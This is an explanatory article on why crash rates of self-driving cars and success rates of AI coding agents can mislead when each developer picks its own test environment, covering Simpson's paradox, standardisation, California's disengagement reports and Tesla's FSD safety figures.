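# Comparing AI systems evaluated in environments each developer chose for itself

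## Why can a better score come from a worse system?

Companies that build self-driving cars publish crash rates, and companies that build AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out a multi-step task, such as repairing software) publish the share of tasks their agents complete. The environment behind these figures is usually self-chosen, meaning that the developer selected the roads, tasks, users or settings for the evaluation it reports. The public safety record of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is an example. Through June 2026, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver, including about 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles and 30 million in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo would probably have a different crash rate if it ran the same software in a different set of cities.

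When one company's figure is better than another's, readers therefore cannot tell whether its software was better or its driving was easier, and in some cases the worse system gets the better figure.

### What a reported result depends on

The *system* is the product being compared, either driving software with its car and sensors or a language model with the software that lets it act. Its *environment* is what it meets during the evaluation. This includes the *task mix*, which is the share of each kind of driving or task, and the *operating conditions*, which are everything around the system during the test, such as tools, time, money, number of attempts and human help. The result also depends on the rule for counting an event as a failure or a success. A developer may choose both the environment and this rule, but the reader usually wants to know only about the system.

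Human drivers give an idea of how much the task mix matters. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, computed crash rates from public police and mileage records for 2022. American passenger vehicles had 19% more police-reported crashes per mile on surface streets than on all roads together. In San Francisco County the difference was 33%. Places differ more than road types do: after a correction for unreported crashes, San Francisco had 5.82 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles on surface streets, against 1.76 nationally. Some of that gap may be due to the drivers, but it would be odd to conclude that San Franciscans drive three times worse than other Americans. (The study comes from Waymo, which looks better when the human rate in its cities is high. Anyone can recompute the figures, though.)

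Operating conditions can matter as much. A human driver who takes over in a dangerous situation prevents crashes that the software would have had alone. A coding agent with ten attempts at a task will solve more tasks than the same agent with one.

Counting rules also differ between companies. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks on Texas highways, told Heavy Duty Trucking that it had driven more than 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026 with no collision "attributed" to its system. If another driver rear-ended one of their vehicles, the crash would count under Waymo's rule but might not under Aurora's. Regulators change their rules too. Since June 2025, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has exempted companies from reporting some automated-car crashes with expected damage of $1,000 or less (*Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*,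 2025). A company's reported count could have dropped that month with no change to its cars.

Any count of failures also needs a measure of *exposure*, the amount of activity in which a failure could have occurred, such as miles driven or tasks attempted. Aurora's zero, for example, covers 250,000 miles. By Scanlon and colleagues' figures, American vehicles of all kinds had 3.29 police-reported crash involvements per million miles in 2022, or about 0.8 per 250,000 miles. If crashes are independent, a vehicle with that average rate has a 44% chance of driving that far without one, and a higher chance of driving that far without one that is its driver's fault. So the zero is good news, but weak evidence that the trucks are safer than human drivers.

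Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, treat exposure as part of what an evaluation measures, rather than as a correction to make afterwards. They extend this beyond cars to AI models, since a model with more users will accumulate more failures even if it is no less reliable.

### Why developers test in different places

Every automated car has an *operational design domain*, the roads, places, weather, speeds and times its makers designed it for. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, uses the engineering society SAE's definition and lists limits on geography, time of day and traffic, among others. The domain sets the conditions a car may drive in, but not how much it drives in each. Two fleets permitted in the same city have different task mixes if one drives mostly at night and the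 other mostly at rush hour.

Developers can have good reasons to choose a narrow domain. The cautious course is to start a service where the developer can show that it is safe. Guidance from the University of York on autonomous systems tells developers to consider further restricting the conditions they have defined if they cannot demonstrate enough safety under them. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Aurora widened its domain in steps, starting with the Dallas to Houston route, then adding night driving, and then El Paso. Waymo has grown city by city, reaching a total of 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Customers also shape the environment. A freight company drives on highways because that is where freight travels, and a firm that sells a coding agent to banks will test it on the kind of code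 that banks have.

A developer can also make choices to improve its published number. It can accumulate miles on easy roads, postpone a difficult city until next year, test its agent on tasks that suit it, or decide which crashes count after seeing them. Outsiders will find this hard to distinguish from caution or commercial sense. The motive doesn't affect the average, since a company that chose freeways for safety gets the same favorable result as one that chose them to look good. The motive matters more when a reader decides how far to trust the company about what it left out. Lin and colleagues point out that the operator often holds the only complete records of exposure and also has an interest in the result. They do not think this makes its analyses invalid, and in many cases nobody else could do them.

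### Three questions about the same two numbers

Suppose two companies each publish a crash rate. People who ask which company is better may mean any of the following:

1. Which system did better where it was used?
2. Which would do better if both were in the same place?
3. Which would do better in my own setting?

An insurer that covered both fleets last year may want to know which one crashed less per mile. Overall crash rates answer that, provided both companies count crashes the same way. An engineer or investor who wants to know whose software is better needs to know how the two would compare in the same place, which nobody has observed because neither company drove the other's miles. A city deciding which company to admit, or a software team choosing an agent, needs to know how each system would perform on its own streets or code. Results from elsewhere help them only to the extent that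 they carry over to those conditions.

Readers often take a published claim about one of these questions as an answer to another. In June, Waymo (2026) reported that, across more than 220 million miles, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas over the same period. This same-place comparison with human drivers doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than another company's, or how they would do in a city with snow from November to March.

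### A worked example

Two invented companies have each driven 10 million miles, Company A mostly on freeways and Company B mostly in the city. Rates are in crashes per million miles, and fractional crash counts are averages.

| Road | A: miles | A: crashes | A: rate | B: miles | B: crashes | B: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 9 million | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1 million | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| City | 1 million | 3.2 | 3.2 | 9 million | 21.6 | 2.4 |
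| All roads | 10 million | 10.4 | 1.04 | 10 million | 22.2 | 2.22 |

B's crash rate is 25% lower than A's both on freeways and in the city, but more than twice as high overall.

Nothing is wrong with the sums. An overall rate is an average of the rates on each kind of road, weighted by the share of miles driven there:

- A: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 3.2 = 1.04
- B: 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.22

The weights are the task mix. City driving is about four times as dangerous per mile as freeway driving for both companies, and B does nine times as much of it. If B drove A's mix, its rate would be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 2.4 = 0.78, against A's 1.04. If A drove B's mix, its rate would be 2.96, against B's 2.22. (Statisticians call this kind of recalculation standardisation.)

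So A has the better overall record even though B drives better on the same kind of road. B is also the better choice for a reader who drives on any mixture of these freeways and streets, because it is ahead on both. If each company led on one kind of road, the better choice would depend on the reader's own mix. The table is not much help for roads unlike these, such as icy mountain passes.

In this example, freeways and city streets are *strata*, the parts of the environment within which results are compared. A stratum can be much narrower, such as city streets at night.

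This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by the statistician Edward Simpson, though Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule had described it about half a century earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early Covid-19 data. A larger share of known cases were fatal in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China.

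An overall rate always lies between the lowest and highest of the rates that go into it, so A's must be from 0.8 to 3.2 and B's from 0.6 to 2.4. These ranges overlap, so either company can come out ahead, depending on each one's mix of freeway and city driving. If A does 10% of its driving in the city, B falls behind once city driving makes up more than about 24% of B's miles. If B's city rate were below 0.8, A's freeway rate, no mix could make B look worse.

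Complete reversals may be uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which they occurred in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. That is only mildly reassuring, because companies do not choose their roads at random. A task mix can also mislead without reversing the ranking. If 20% of B's driving were in the city, its overall rate would be 0.96, and its 25% advantage would look like 8%.

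The example also shows that a company could improve its overall rate without changing its software. If B adds 40 million freeway miles at its usual rate of 0.6, its overall rate falls from 2.22 to 0.92, which is below A's.

### Confounding, and when not to split

Road type is a *confounder* in this example. It affects the crash rate and is also linked to which company is driving, so comparing the companies' overall crash rates partly compares freeways with city streets. The reversal requires both links. If city streets and freeways were equally dangerous for each company, or if both companies drove the same mix, B would also have the lower crash rate overall. Randomly assigning trips to the two fleets would break the link between company and road type. Outsiders can't do that, so they have to compare the companies within each road type after the trips have been driven.

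Splitting the data more finely can make a comparison worse. Suppose one car brakes earlier than its rival, so its crashes happen at lower speed and injure fewer people. An analyst who compares injuries only among crashes at the same speed removes the benefit of the early braking. Speed at impact is partly a result of how the system drives (a mediator, in the language of causal inference), whereas the road is not. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, statistics alone cannot distinguish these two kinds of variable, since the same table of numbers could arise with either. The analyst also has to know something about how the events came about.

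Limits on where a system operates raise a similar difficulty. A company may keep its cars off freeways because its software cannot handle them. A comparison on city streets alone is fair for city driving, but it misses a weakness that would matter to a customer who commutes by freeway.

### The same problem with coding agents

One developer might test its coding agent mostly on small, tidy repositories (a repository is a project's collection of code) with clear instructions, while another tests mostly on large, old ones where a fix in one file often breaks others. The second agent could have a higher success rate on both kinds of repository and still report a much lower overall rate, because most of its attempts were at tasks that every agent fails more often.

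Records from GitHub, where many programmers share code, suggest that such differences are large enough to matter. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, studied 7,156 pull requests from five agents. Pull requests are proposed changes that a project's maintainers accept or reject. Users rather than developers chose these tasks, but the averaging works the same way. Maintainers accepted 82% of documentation changes and 66% of new features, and the mix of tasks varied between agents. Bug fixes made up 42% of GitHub Copilot's requests, while new features made up 53% of Claude Code's. Devin's overall acceptance rate was lower than that of OpenAI's Codex (61.6% against 77.9%), but its rate for writing tests was higher (64.7% against 59.6%).

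I would not make too much of the reversal on tests, which did not pass the study's threshold for statistical significance.

On bug fixes the gap was wide and did pass it, with maintainers accepting 83.0% of Codex's fixes and 45.6% of Devin's. So the task mix does not explain away Codex's lead, although splitting the results by task shows which tasks the lead comes from.

*Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a full reversal in a larger set of 33,596 pull requests from the same five agents. Overall, maintainers merged 53.8% of requests with a human co-author and 79.8% of those without one. But within four of the five agents, they merged requests with a human co-author more often, by 41 percentage points for Copilot and 34 for Devin. Codex caused most of the reversal. It supplied 65% of all requests, had a high merge rate and almost never listed a co-author, so the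 group without co-authors consisted largely of Codex's work.

Splitting by agent did not settle the question either. When Yu and colleagues compared requests within the same repository, Devin's 34 points shrank to 2. Copilot's advantage was still 36 points, but it fell to 5 among requests with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), a difference that chance could easily explain. Only 38 of Copilot's requests in that last comparison had no co-author, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Splitting by number of commits may also remove part of the effect being measured, since a human who joins in may well add commits, and those commits would then be part of how the help works. The first split that reverses a result is therefore not necessarily the right one.

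### What would settle the example

Someone who knows only the overall rates, 1.04 crashes per million miles for A and 2.22 for B, cannot reconstruct the table. The same rates would arise if both companies had driven the same mix of miles and A really were twice as safe. More miles of the same kind would make each rate more precise but would not resolve this ambiguity.

Public crash data often contain even less. According to the regulator NHTSA's page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, and NHTSA does not adjust the crash counts for miles or operational design domain. A company may also ask NHTSA to keep confidential whether a car was inside its operational design domain when it crashed.

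To resolve the example, a reader needs each company's crashes and miles on freeways and on city streets, eight numbers in all, counted under the same rule. For the two coding agents, a reader needs each agent's attempts and successes on the tidy repositories and on the messy ones, with the same tools, time and number of tries.

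## What did California's disengagement reports show, and why did the state replace them?

California was the first place to make developers of self-driving cars publish their results, even unfavorable ones. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a paper for a hearing, lawmakers permitted testing on public roads in 2012, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued the first testing rules in 2014. These rules required companies with a testing permit to report every year how often their cars had "disengaged".

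The press soon used the reports to rank companies. The Drive, a car magazine, ranked Waymo's system as the most accurate in 2016, followed by those of BMW, Ford and Nissan, though it noted that the data did not account for differences in driving conditions.

### What companies had to file

A car disengages when its automated driving switches off and a person has to drive. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required companies to report a disengagement only if the technology had failed or the test driver had to take control immediately for safety. They did not have to report routine takeovers, such as a driver parking the car at the depot.

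Each annual report covered December through November. For every disengagement, the company gave the type of road, the circumstances, and who or what switched the system off. It also gave the miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month, but not how many were on freeways and how many on city streets. A reader could count a company's disengagements on city streets but could not calculate their rate per mile.

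Much of the companies' driving never entered the reports. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), a press statement, lists private roads, other states and simulation among the exclusions. Fortune (2017) counted 21 permit holders but only 11 reports for 2016, and some of those merely stated that the company had not tested on public roads. Honda, for instance, was using a closed course. (Some of the other permit holders were new to the state and had another year before their first report.)

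Companies also did not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, which they need to sell rides, so much of their driving dropped out of the record once their cars were good enough for paying customers. This mattered more as Waymo grew. All companies together drove just over 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025. By the Assembly paper's count, Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles from 2023 through September 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers.

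### Four companies in 2016

The counts and miles below come from Harris's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* and from *Doing the Math* (2017), a blog post that went through the filings company by company.

| Company | Disengagements | Miles | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 124 | 635,868 | 0.20 |
| BMW | 1 | 638 | 1.57 |
| Tesla | 182 | 550 | 331 |
| Bosch | 1,442 | 983 | 1,467 |

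On these figures, Bosch's cars disengaged about 7,500 times as often as Waymo's. Differences in software quality can explain very little of that gap.

Bosch reported about three disengagements every two miles, which looks more like a test procedure than repeated breakdowns. In its first report, a year earlier, it had described all 625 of its disengagements as planned technology tests, according to ITS International. Planned tests arguably didn't belong in the reports, as Robohub pointed out about similar entries from Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors. If Bosch also counted planned tests in 2016, its record looked very bad because it reported too much.

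Tesla's number comes almost entirely from four cars on one long weekend in October, when the company may have been filming a promotional video. The year before, Tesla had reported no disengagements, and Consumer Watchdog, a consumer group, noted that the company had not stated its mileage.

BMW's single disengagement happened on Highway 101, where the car had trouble with unclear lane markings. BMW's rate was eight times Waymo's, but it drove only 638 miles. If disengagements occur independently, a car with Waymo's rate would have a 12% chance of at least one over that distance. Without its one disengagement, BMW would have ranked first in the table.

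Waymo's own figure counts only some of its drivers' takeovers. Harris reports that they took over many thousands of times a year, and that the company afterwards simulated what the car would have done if they had not. It reported a takeover only if the simulated car did something unsafe. The regulation arguably allowed this, since it covered takeovers in which safety had required the driver to act. But the practice could greatly lower the reported rate. A company that drove Waymo's miles and reported 2,000 takeovers would have had a rate of 3.1, twice BMW's. Many takeovers are routine, so Waymo had good reason not to count them all, but outsiders could not check how its simulator had sorted them.

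Other companies used their discretion over what to report without a simulator. Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country* found that an incident involving a Cruise car was missing from the company's 2017 report. Cruise replied that the system had not failed and that there had been no immediate need to disengage for safety. Both judgments may well be right, but Cruise made them itself.

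### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise's 2017 report shows how much disengagement rates may depend on where the cars are tested. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Need Humans Less and Less, California Data Shows* puts Cruise's total at 105 disengagements in 131,676 miles, or 0.8 per 1,000 miles. Waymo's rate that year was 0.18, less than a quarter of Cruise's, according to Claims Journal (2018). But Consumer Watchdog notes that Cruise drove over 125,000 of its miles, about 95%, in San Francisco, whereas Waymo also tested in suburbs and on freeways.

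The difference in streets could explain the whole gap. Suppose that a tenth of Waymo's miles were on streets as hard as San Francisco's, and that its cars disengaged there as often as Cruise's did. If its rate on the other nine tenths was 0.11, its overall rate would still have been 0.18, even though the two systems were equally good in the city. The filings didn't break down mileage by type of road, which would have helped to show whether this was so.

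The same report shows that disengagement counts don't measure crashes. Cruise's cars were involved in 21 of the 27 crashes that companies reported statewide over the period, and in September and October Cruise had more crashes than disengagements. A car that another driver hits from behind may never disengage. Cruise attributed its crashes at least partly to the difficulty of driving in San Francisco. That is plausible, but outsiders could not test it either.

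By 2019 the two companies were almost level, at 13,219 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 12,221 for Cruise. Cruise was still doing all its California testing in San Francisco. A reader who adjusted for location might have ranked Cruise ahead, but only by assuming that both companies counted disengagements the same way.

### The critics and the defense

Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* quotes Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, as saying that comparing companies' disengagement rates was "worse than meaningless" because it created perverse incentives. A company could look good by registering in California and never testing there. It could look even better by driving many easy freeway miles in the state and doing its real testing elsewhere. Tesla came close to the first of these in 2019, whatever its reasons, when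 it reported a single autonomous trip of 12 miles with no disengagements.

Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving team and was then running Aurora, told Claims Journal that judging a company by its disengagement rate creates an "odd incentive" for safety drivers, who would feel pressure and hesitate. A driver who hesitates to take over puts people at risk, and one who hesitates to switch the system on before a difficult junction keeps hard miles out of the record. Urmson's argument could be right even though Aurora, which was shifting from road tests to simulation, stood to gain if the public stopped counting road disengagements.

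The law firm Fenwick made a related complaint that the metric rewarded easier testing and favored road miles over virtual tests from which engineers might learn more. Even Waymo, which had the best figure of the large programs, said the metric gave no relevant insight into what its system could do.

Some of the companies' objections were less convincing. In early 2018 Cruise said its "rapid rate of improvement" made it confident that it could deploy cars safely in 2019, and pointed to its reported disengagement rate. Two years later its founder, Kyle Vogt, called it a "myth" that disengagements give a meaningful signal of readiness for commercial use. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specializes in autonomous vehicles, found some of the industry's complaints valid and others "disingenuous", because companies were not adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement. The state already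 required those explanations, and the companies that complained about missing context could have supplied it.

The case for the reports was that they were the only standardized public measure of the technology in the US. Arizona and Florida attracted testing partly because they required no such disclosure. The reports were also useful for purposes other than ranking, such as showing who was testing seriously. In 2016, Waymo drove over 95% of all the reported miles, while several famous carmakers drove fewer than 1,000 each.

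The reports were probably better at showing a company's progress than at comparing it with others. Waymo's disengagement rate fell from 0.8 per 1,000 miles in its first report to 0.2 in its second. The number of takeovers that prevented a collision, according to its simulations, fell from 13 to 9, although it drove 50% more miles. This is decent evidence of improvement, provided that Waymo did not change its roads or its simulator much between the two reports. Smith wanted to know whether the car could have pulled over safely by itself when the system switched itself off.

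### What replaced the reports in 2026

A DMV spokesman warned in 2020 that the reports were not intended to compare companies. The department said again on February 20, 2026, that they were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". It also announced a plan to replace them, and adopted the new rules on April 28.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department no longer considered disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety. Companies had argued that many disengagements are routine or precautionary, and the department agreed. The statement describes the old rule as requiring companies to report any deactivation, including routine ones, but the old regulation covered only failures and takeovers required for safety. Given this discrepancy, it is not surprising that companies also differed on what counted.

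According to the California DMV's memo to manufacturers, *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), crash reports began on April 28 and monthly reports on August 26, with the first quarterly reports on commercial service due by September 30. The reporting sections of the DMV's adopted text do not keep the old reporting duty in force in the meantime, so it appears to have lapsed on April 28. The last annual report stopped at November 2025, so companies apparently never had to file a regular report on takeovers that happened in the following winter and spring.

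The new rules have five main measures:

| Measure | What companies file | What it repairs | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | Autonomous miles in testing and commercial service | Includes deployment | No split by road, area or time of day |
| System failures | Takeovers by a human in response to a malfunction, with time, place and cause | Companies cannot leave out a failure because a simulation ended well | Companies judge what was a malfunction |
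| Immobilizations | Driverless cars stuck in a traffic lane until a person drives or retrieves them | Covers cars without a safety driver, including in commercial service | Leaves out cars that block a lane and then drive on by themselves |
| Hard braking | Braking at over 5 m/s² for at least half a second that cuts speed by at least 3 m/s | A numerical threshold decides what counts | Covers only testing, on roads with limits of 35 mph or more |
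| Crashes | The reports that companies send to the federal regulator | Applies to every permit, and continues if the federal rule ends | Counts still need adjusting for miles and conditions |

The rule on system failures is stricter than the old one in that companies can't apply Waymo's simulation filter to anything that qualifies as a failure. But it is looser about which takeovers they must report. Suppose a test driver grabs the wheel because the car has misjudged a cyclist, while all its parts are working normally. The old rule clearly covered that if safety required the takeover, but the new one covers it only if the misjudgment is a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably "on a sustained basis". A company could argue it either way, because the definition includes "degraded" performance.

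Immobilization reports give the DMV a direct source of information about stranded cars, which it had been learning about from social media and the news. In December 2025, a power outage in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and left Waymo cars stopped on the roads. According to the Assembly paper, the cars ultimately completed their trips, so some of those stops might not count under the new definition.

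Hard braking is the measure least open to interpretation. It is also linked to crashes, since 58% of the autonomous-car crashes that companies reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. But a fleet could have a lower rate because it drives on easier roads. A fleet that stays on streets with limits below 35 mph will report no hard braking, even if it often brakes hard, while all its miles still count toward the mileage total. Good drivers also need to brake hard sometimes.

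Since July, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when they see an autonomous car break a traffic law. The company must forward the notice to the DMV but doesn't decide whether the violation happened.

The regular reports still exclude simulation and most driving in other states. Heavy trucks are a partial exception, since their makers can count some out-of-state miles toward a California permit. They have to file data on those miles, and the DMV decides whether the roads, speeds and climate were similar enough to California's.

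For both commercial fleets and testing, the new forms give the latitude and longitude of each failure, immobilization and hard-braking event to four decimal places, which is usually precise enough to identify the street. They do not show where the miles were driven in comparable detail. An analyst with such filings from the two invented companies in the earlier example could map Company B's failures but would not know that nine tenths of its driving was in the city.

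## How can crash rates be adjusted for where, when and by whom the cars were driven?

If a company reveals how many miles it drove on each kind of road, an analyst can work out how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles and compare that with the company's count. Epidemiologists have long compared deaths in populations of different ages this way. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to find out how much humans drive in each place and at each hour, and to decide which humans, cars and crashes to include.

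### Standardisation step by step

Of the two invented companies, A drove 9 million miles on freeways and 1 million in the city, and B did the reverse. Suppose human drivers in the area have 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 4 in the city, and split their miles evenly between the two. Their overall rate is then 2.5 crashes per million miles. A's overall rate of 1.04 is 58% lower than that, and B's rate of 2.22 is only 11% lower.

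Standardisation replaces the 2.5 with a human rate that fits each company's roads:

1. Divide the driving into strata, here freeways and city streets.
2. Find the human crash rate in each stratum.
3. Multiply each human rate by the miles that the *system* drove in that stratum.
4. Add up the results to get the expected number of crashes.

If m is the system's mileage in a stratum and h is the human rate there, then

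expected crashes = m₁h₁ + m₂h₂ + … (one term for each stratum)

Dividing the expected crashes by the system's total miles gives an adjusted human baseline. Dividing the system's actual crashes by the expected crashes gives the *observed-to-expected ratio*. A ratio of 1 means the system crashed as often as human drivers would have on the same miles, and a ratio of 0.5 means half as often.

| Company | Expected crashes | Observed crashes | Ratio |
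|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 13 | 10.4 | 0.80 |
| B | 1 × 1 + 9 × 4 = 37 | 22.2 | 0.60 |

So A had 20% fewer crashes than humans would have had on its roads, and B had 40% fewer.

These ratios happen to rank the two companies correctly, but that is not guaranteed. Suppose both companies ran identical software that crashed half as often as humans on freeways and exactly as often in the city. The ratio would be 0.65 for A and 0.99 for B, because B drives mostly in the city, where the software has no advantage.

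### Tesla's Autopilot claims from 2018 to 2021

Tesla began publishing quarterly safety reports in 2018. They gave the average distance between crashes for cars on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises, and for cars that humans drove themselves with only safety features such as automatic emergency braking switched on. From mid-2018 to early 2021, the Autopilot group had 43% fewer crashes per mile. Tesla did not say how much of either group's driving was on freeways.

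In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) filled in the missing figures with data from two other studies. In the first, MIT researchers recorded the driving of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as freeways, made up 93% of the Autopilot miles but only 30% of the manual miles. The relative risk of the two road types came from a US national study that recorded 3,500 drivers between 2012 and 2014. Those drivers had 2.01 times as many fairly serious crashes per mile on other roads as on freeways.

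If the freeway risk is 1, the road mix alone gives these relative crash rates:

- Autopilot: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07
- Manual: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

Because of the mix of roads they were driven on, cars using Autopilot would have had 37% fewer crashes per mile than manually driven cars even if Autopilot had made no difference to safety. In Tesla's figures, the crash rate with Autopilot was 0.57 times the rate for manual driving. Dividing that by 0.63, the ratio expected from road mix alone, gives about 0.90. Goodall therefore estimated that Autopilot cars had 10% fewer crashes than manually driven ones on comparable roads, although they had more in two of the 11 quarters.

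The 10% is uncertain because it depends heavily on the 2.01. Goodall had to guess which crashes in the national study best matched Tesla's definition, which required an airbag or similar restraint to deploy, and chose those that were severe or serious enough to report to the police. If minor crashes are included, other roads were 3.4 times as risky as freeways, and the same calculation gives Autopilot cars about 30% more crashes. If only airbag crashes count, the two kinds of road were about equally risky and Autopilot's full advantage remains, but the study contained only about nine such crashes.

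Tesla's own data for 2025 show that manually driven Teslas had 3.5 times as many airbag-level collisions per mile off highways as on them. Replacing the 2.01 ratio with 3.5 makes Autopilot about a third worse than manual driving. Tesla may classify roads differently from the MIT researchers, so this result is a reason to distrust the 10% estimate but not a better estimate.

Goodall also adjusted for drivers' ages. In a survey of Tesla owners, under 1% were younger than 25 and nearly half were between 55 and 74. Among licensed American drivers, 12% were younger than 25. Adjusting to the national mix of ages raised Tesla drivers' crash rates by about 11%. This barely affects a comparison of Autopilot with manual driving, because Goodall applied the same ages to both groups, but it matters whenever Tesla compares its cars with the American average.

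### Tesla's claims since November 2025

In its last report by the old method, for the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot (InsideEVs, 2025). That was about nine times the national average of 702,000 miles per crash.

In November 2025 Tesla dropped Autopilot from the comparison and reported only on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also drives on city streets while a human supervises. It now gives separate figures for highways and other roads. A "major collision" is one that deploys an airbag or another single-use restraint. Teslarati (2026) and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reported these figures from a February update, for all roads in North America:

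| Vehicles | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Teslas on FSD | 5.30 million |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.18 million |
| Teslas driven manually, without those features | 855,000 |
| US average | 660,000 |

FSD cars went eight times as far between major collisions as the average American vehicle. By November 2026, Tesla was claiming nine times fewer collisions, the newsletter writer Motorhead reports in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026).

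Most of that advantage has little to do with FSD. A human driving a modern Tesla already goes 3.3 times as far between major collisions as the average American vehicle, and switching to FSD multiplies that distance by another 2.4. The first factor reflects the car, its owner and the way Tesla counts crashes. Most published criticism concerns this factor.

Koopman (2025) objected in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that essentially all new cars are safer than the average American car, which is more than 12 years old and often lacks features that are now standard. In May 2026, Reuters examined Tesla's method with the help of 11 traffic-safety researchers and reported that the average Tesla was 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for the average American vehicle. Tesla's table supports Koopman's objection, since older Teslas without active safety features did only 30% better than the national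 average.

The crash definitions also differ. Tesla counts its own collisions when an airbag or similar restraint deploys, but the national average it uses for comparison comes from a federal sample of crashes in which a tow truck removed at least one vehicle. Many of those crashes set off no airbag. For Reuters, Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, recalculated Tesla's earlier claim that its cars went ten times as far between crashes. When he used airbag crashes for both Tesla and the national average, the factor fell to about three. If the same correction applies to the February figures, the factor of eight falls below three. Benedetti did not think that even the corrected figure showed FSD to be three times safer than the average driver, because of the comparison's other flaws.

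Separating highways from other roads does little to improve this national comparison. The federal data aren't split this way, so Tesla took the relative risk of the two kinds of road from its own manually driven cars and applied it to the national average. The "US average" for highways therefore assumes that other Americans' crashes divide between highways and other roads the way Tesla owners' crashes do.

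### Comparing Teslas with Teslas

Tesla argues that the most direct and valid comparison is between FSD and manual driving within its own fleet, where the same sensors and software record every collision. This is a good argument because the comparison avoids setting crashes counted by airbag deployment against crashes counted by towing, and it removes most of the problem of vehicle age. Koopman uses the same comparison to ask whether FSD is safer on than off. Tesla's highway figures from November 2025 gave Koopman a factor of 1.8, rather than the 5.9 from using the national average.

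A comparison within the fleet still has to allow for road type, because drivers use FSD more on highways. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission supporting regulatory approval in Europe, has enough data to do this, with major collisions and miles driven in North America from January to October 2025 for each of four classes of road. The human baseline here is manually driven Teslas with active safety features, and rates are per million miles.

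| Road | FSD miles | Manual rate | Expected collisions | Observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1,206 million | 0.213 | 257 | 142 | 0.55 |
| Arterial | 201 million | 0.459 | 92 | 29 | 0.31 |
| Urban collector | 423 million | 0.760 | 321 | 162 | 0.50 |
| Local access | 82 million | 0.999 | 82 | 49 | 0.60 |
| Total | 1,912 million | | 752 | 382 | 0.51 |

The adjustment shrinks FSD's advantage from 61% fewer collisions (a ratio of 0.39) to 49% fewer. This correction is much smaller than Goodall's, partly because FSD did 37% of its driving off highways, compared with 7% for Autopilot in the MIT data.

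With 382 collisions, chance cannot explain a ratio of one half, but drivers' choices might. Drivers decide when to switch FSD on, and Tesla acknowledges that it cannot yet adjust its fleet data for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Koopman cites reports that FSD turns itself off in sun glare, which leaves a human to drive some of the most dangerous miles. Owners who pay for FSD may also be more careful than those who don't. The FSD group contains only cars with a recent version of Tesla's computer, while the manual group's 25 billion miles appear to come from cars of many ages.

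In its submission, Tesla tells regulators to read the results as "observational associations" rather than as estimates of FSD's causal effect. On its public safety page, however, it calls the improvement in safety "clear and undeniable".

Some collisions may also be missing from the FSD count. Tesla includes a collision if FSD was on at any time in the five seconds before it, to allow for drivers who take over at the last moment. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Koopman expects that a longer window would reveal more crashes to which FSD contributed. It would also include some crashes unrelated to FSD, so neither window is obviously right, and an analyst could try both. Koopman also knows of fatal crashes in which, according to Tesla, the car was too badly damaged to send any data. Such crashes could be missing from both groups, which would leave some of the worst crashes out of the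 comparison.

Weighting by road type cannot remove the effect of human supervision, because every FSD mile had a licensed driver who was supposed to be watching and ready to take over. Ten of the researchers Reuters consulted saw this as a basic flaw in comparing FSD with "human drivers". The ratio of 0.51 is encouraging evidence about supervised driving, but it does not measure how Tesla's driverless taxis perform. Those taxis have their own, much shorter record.

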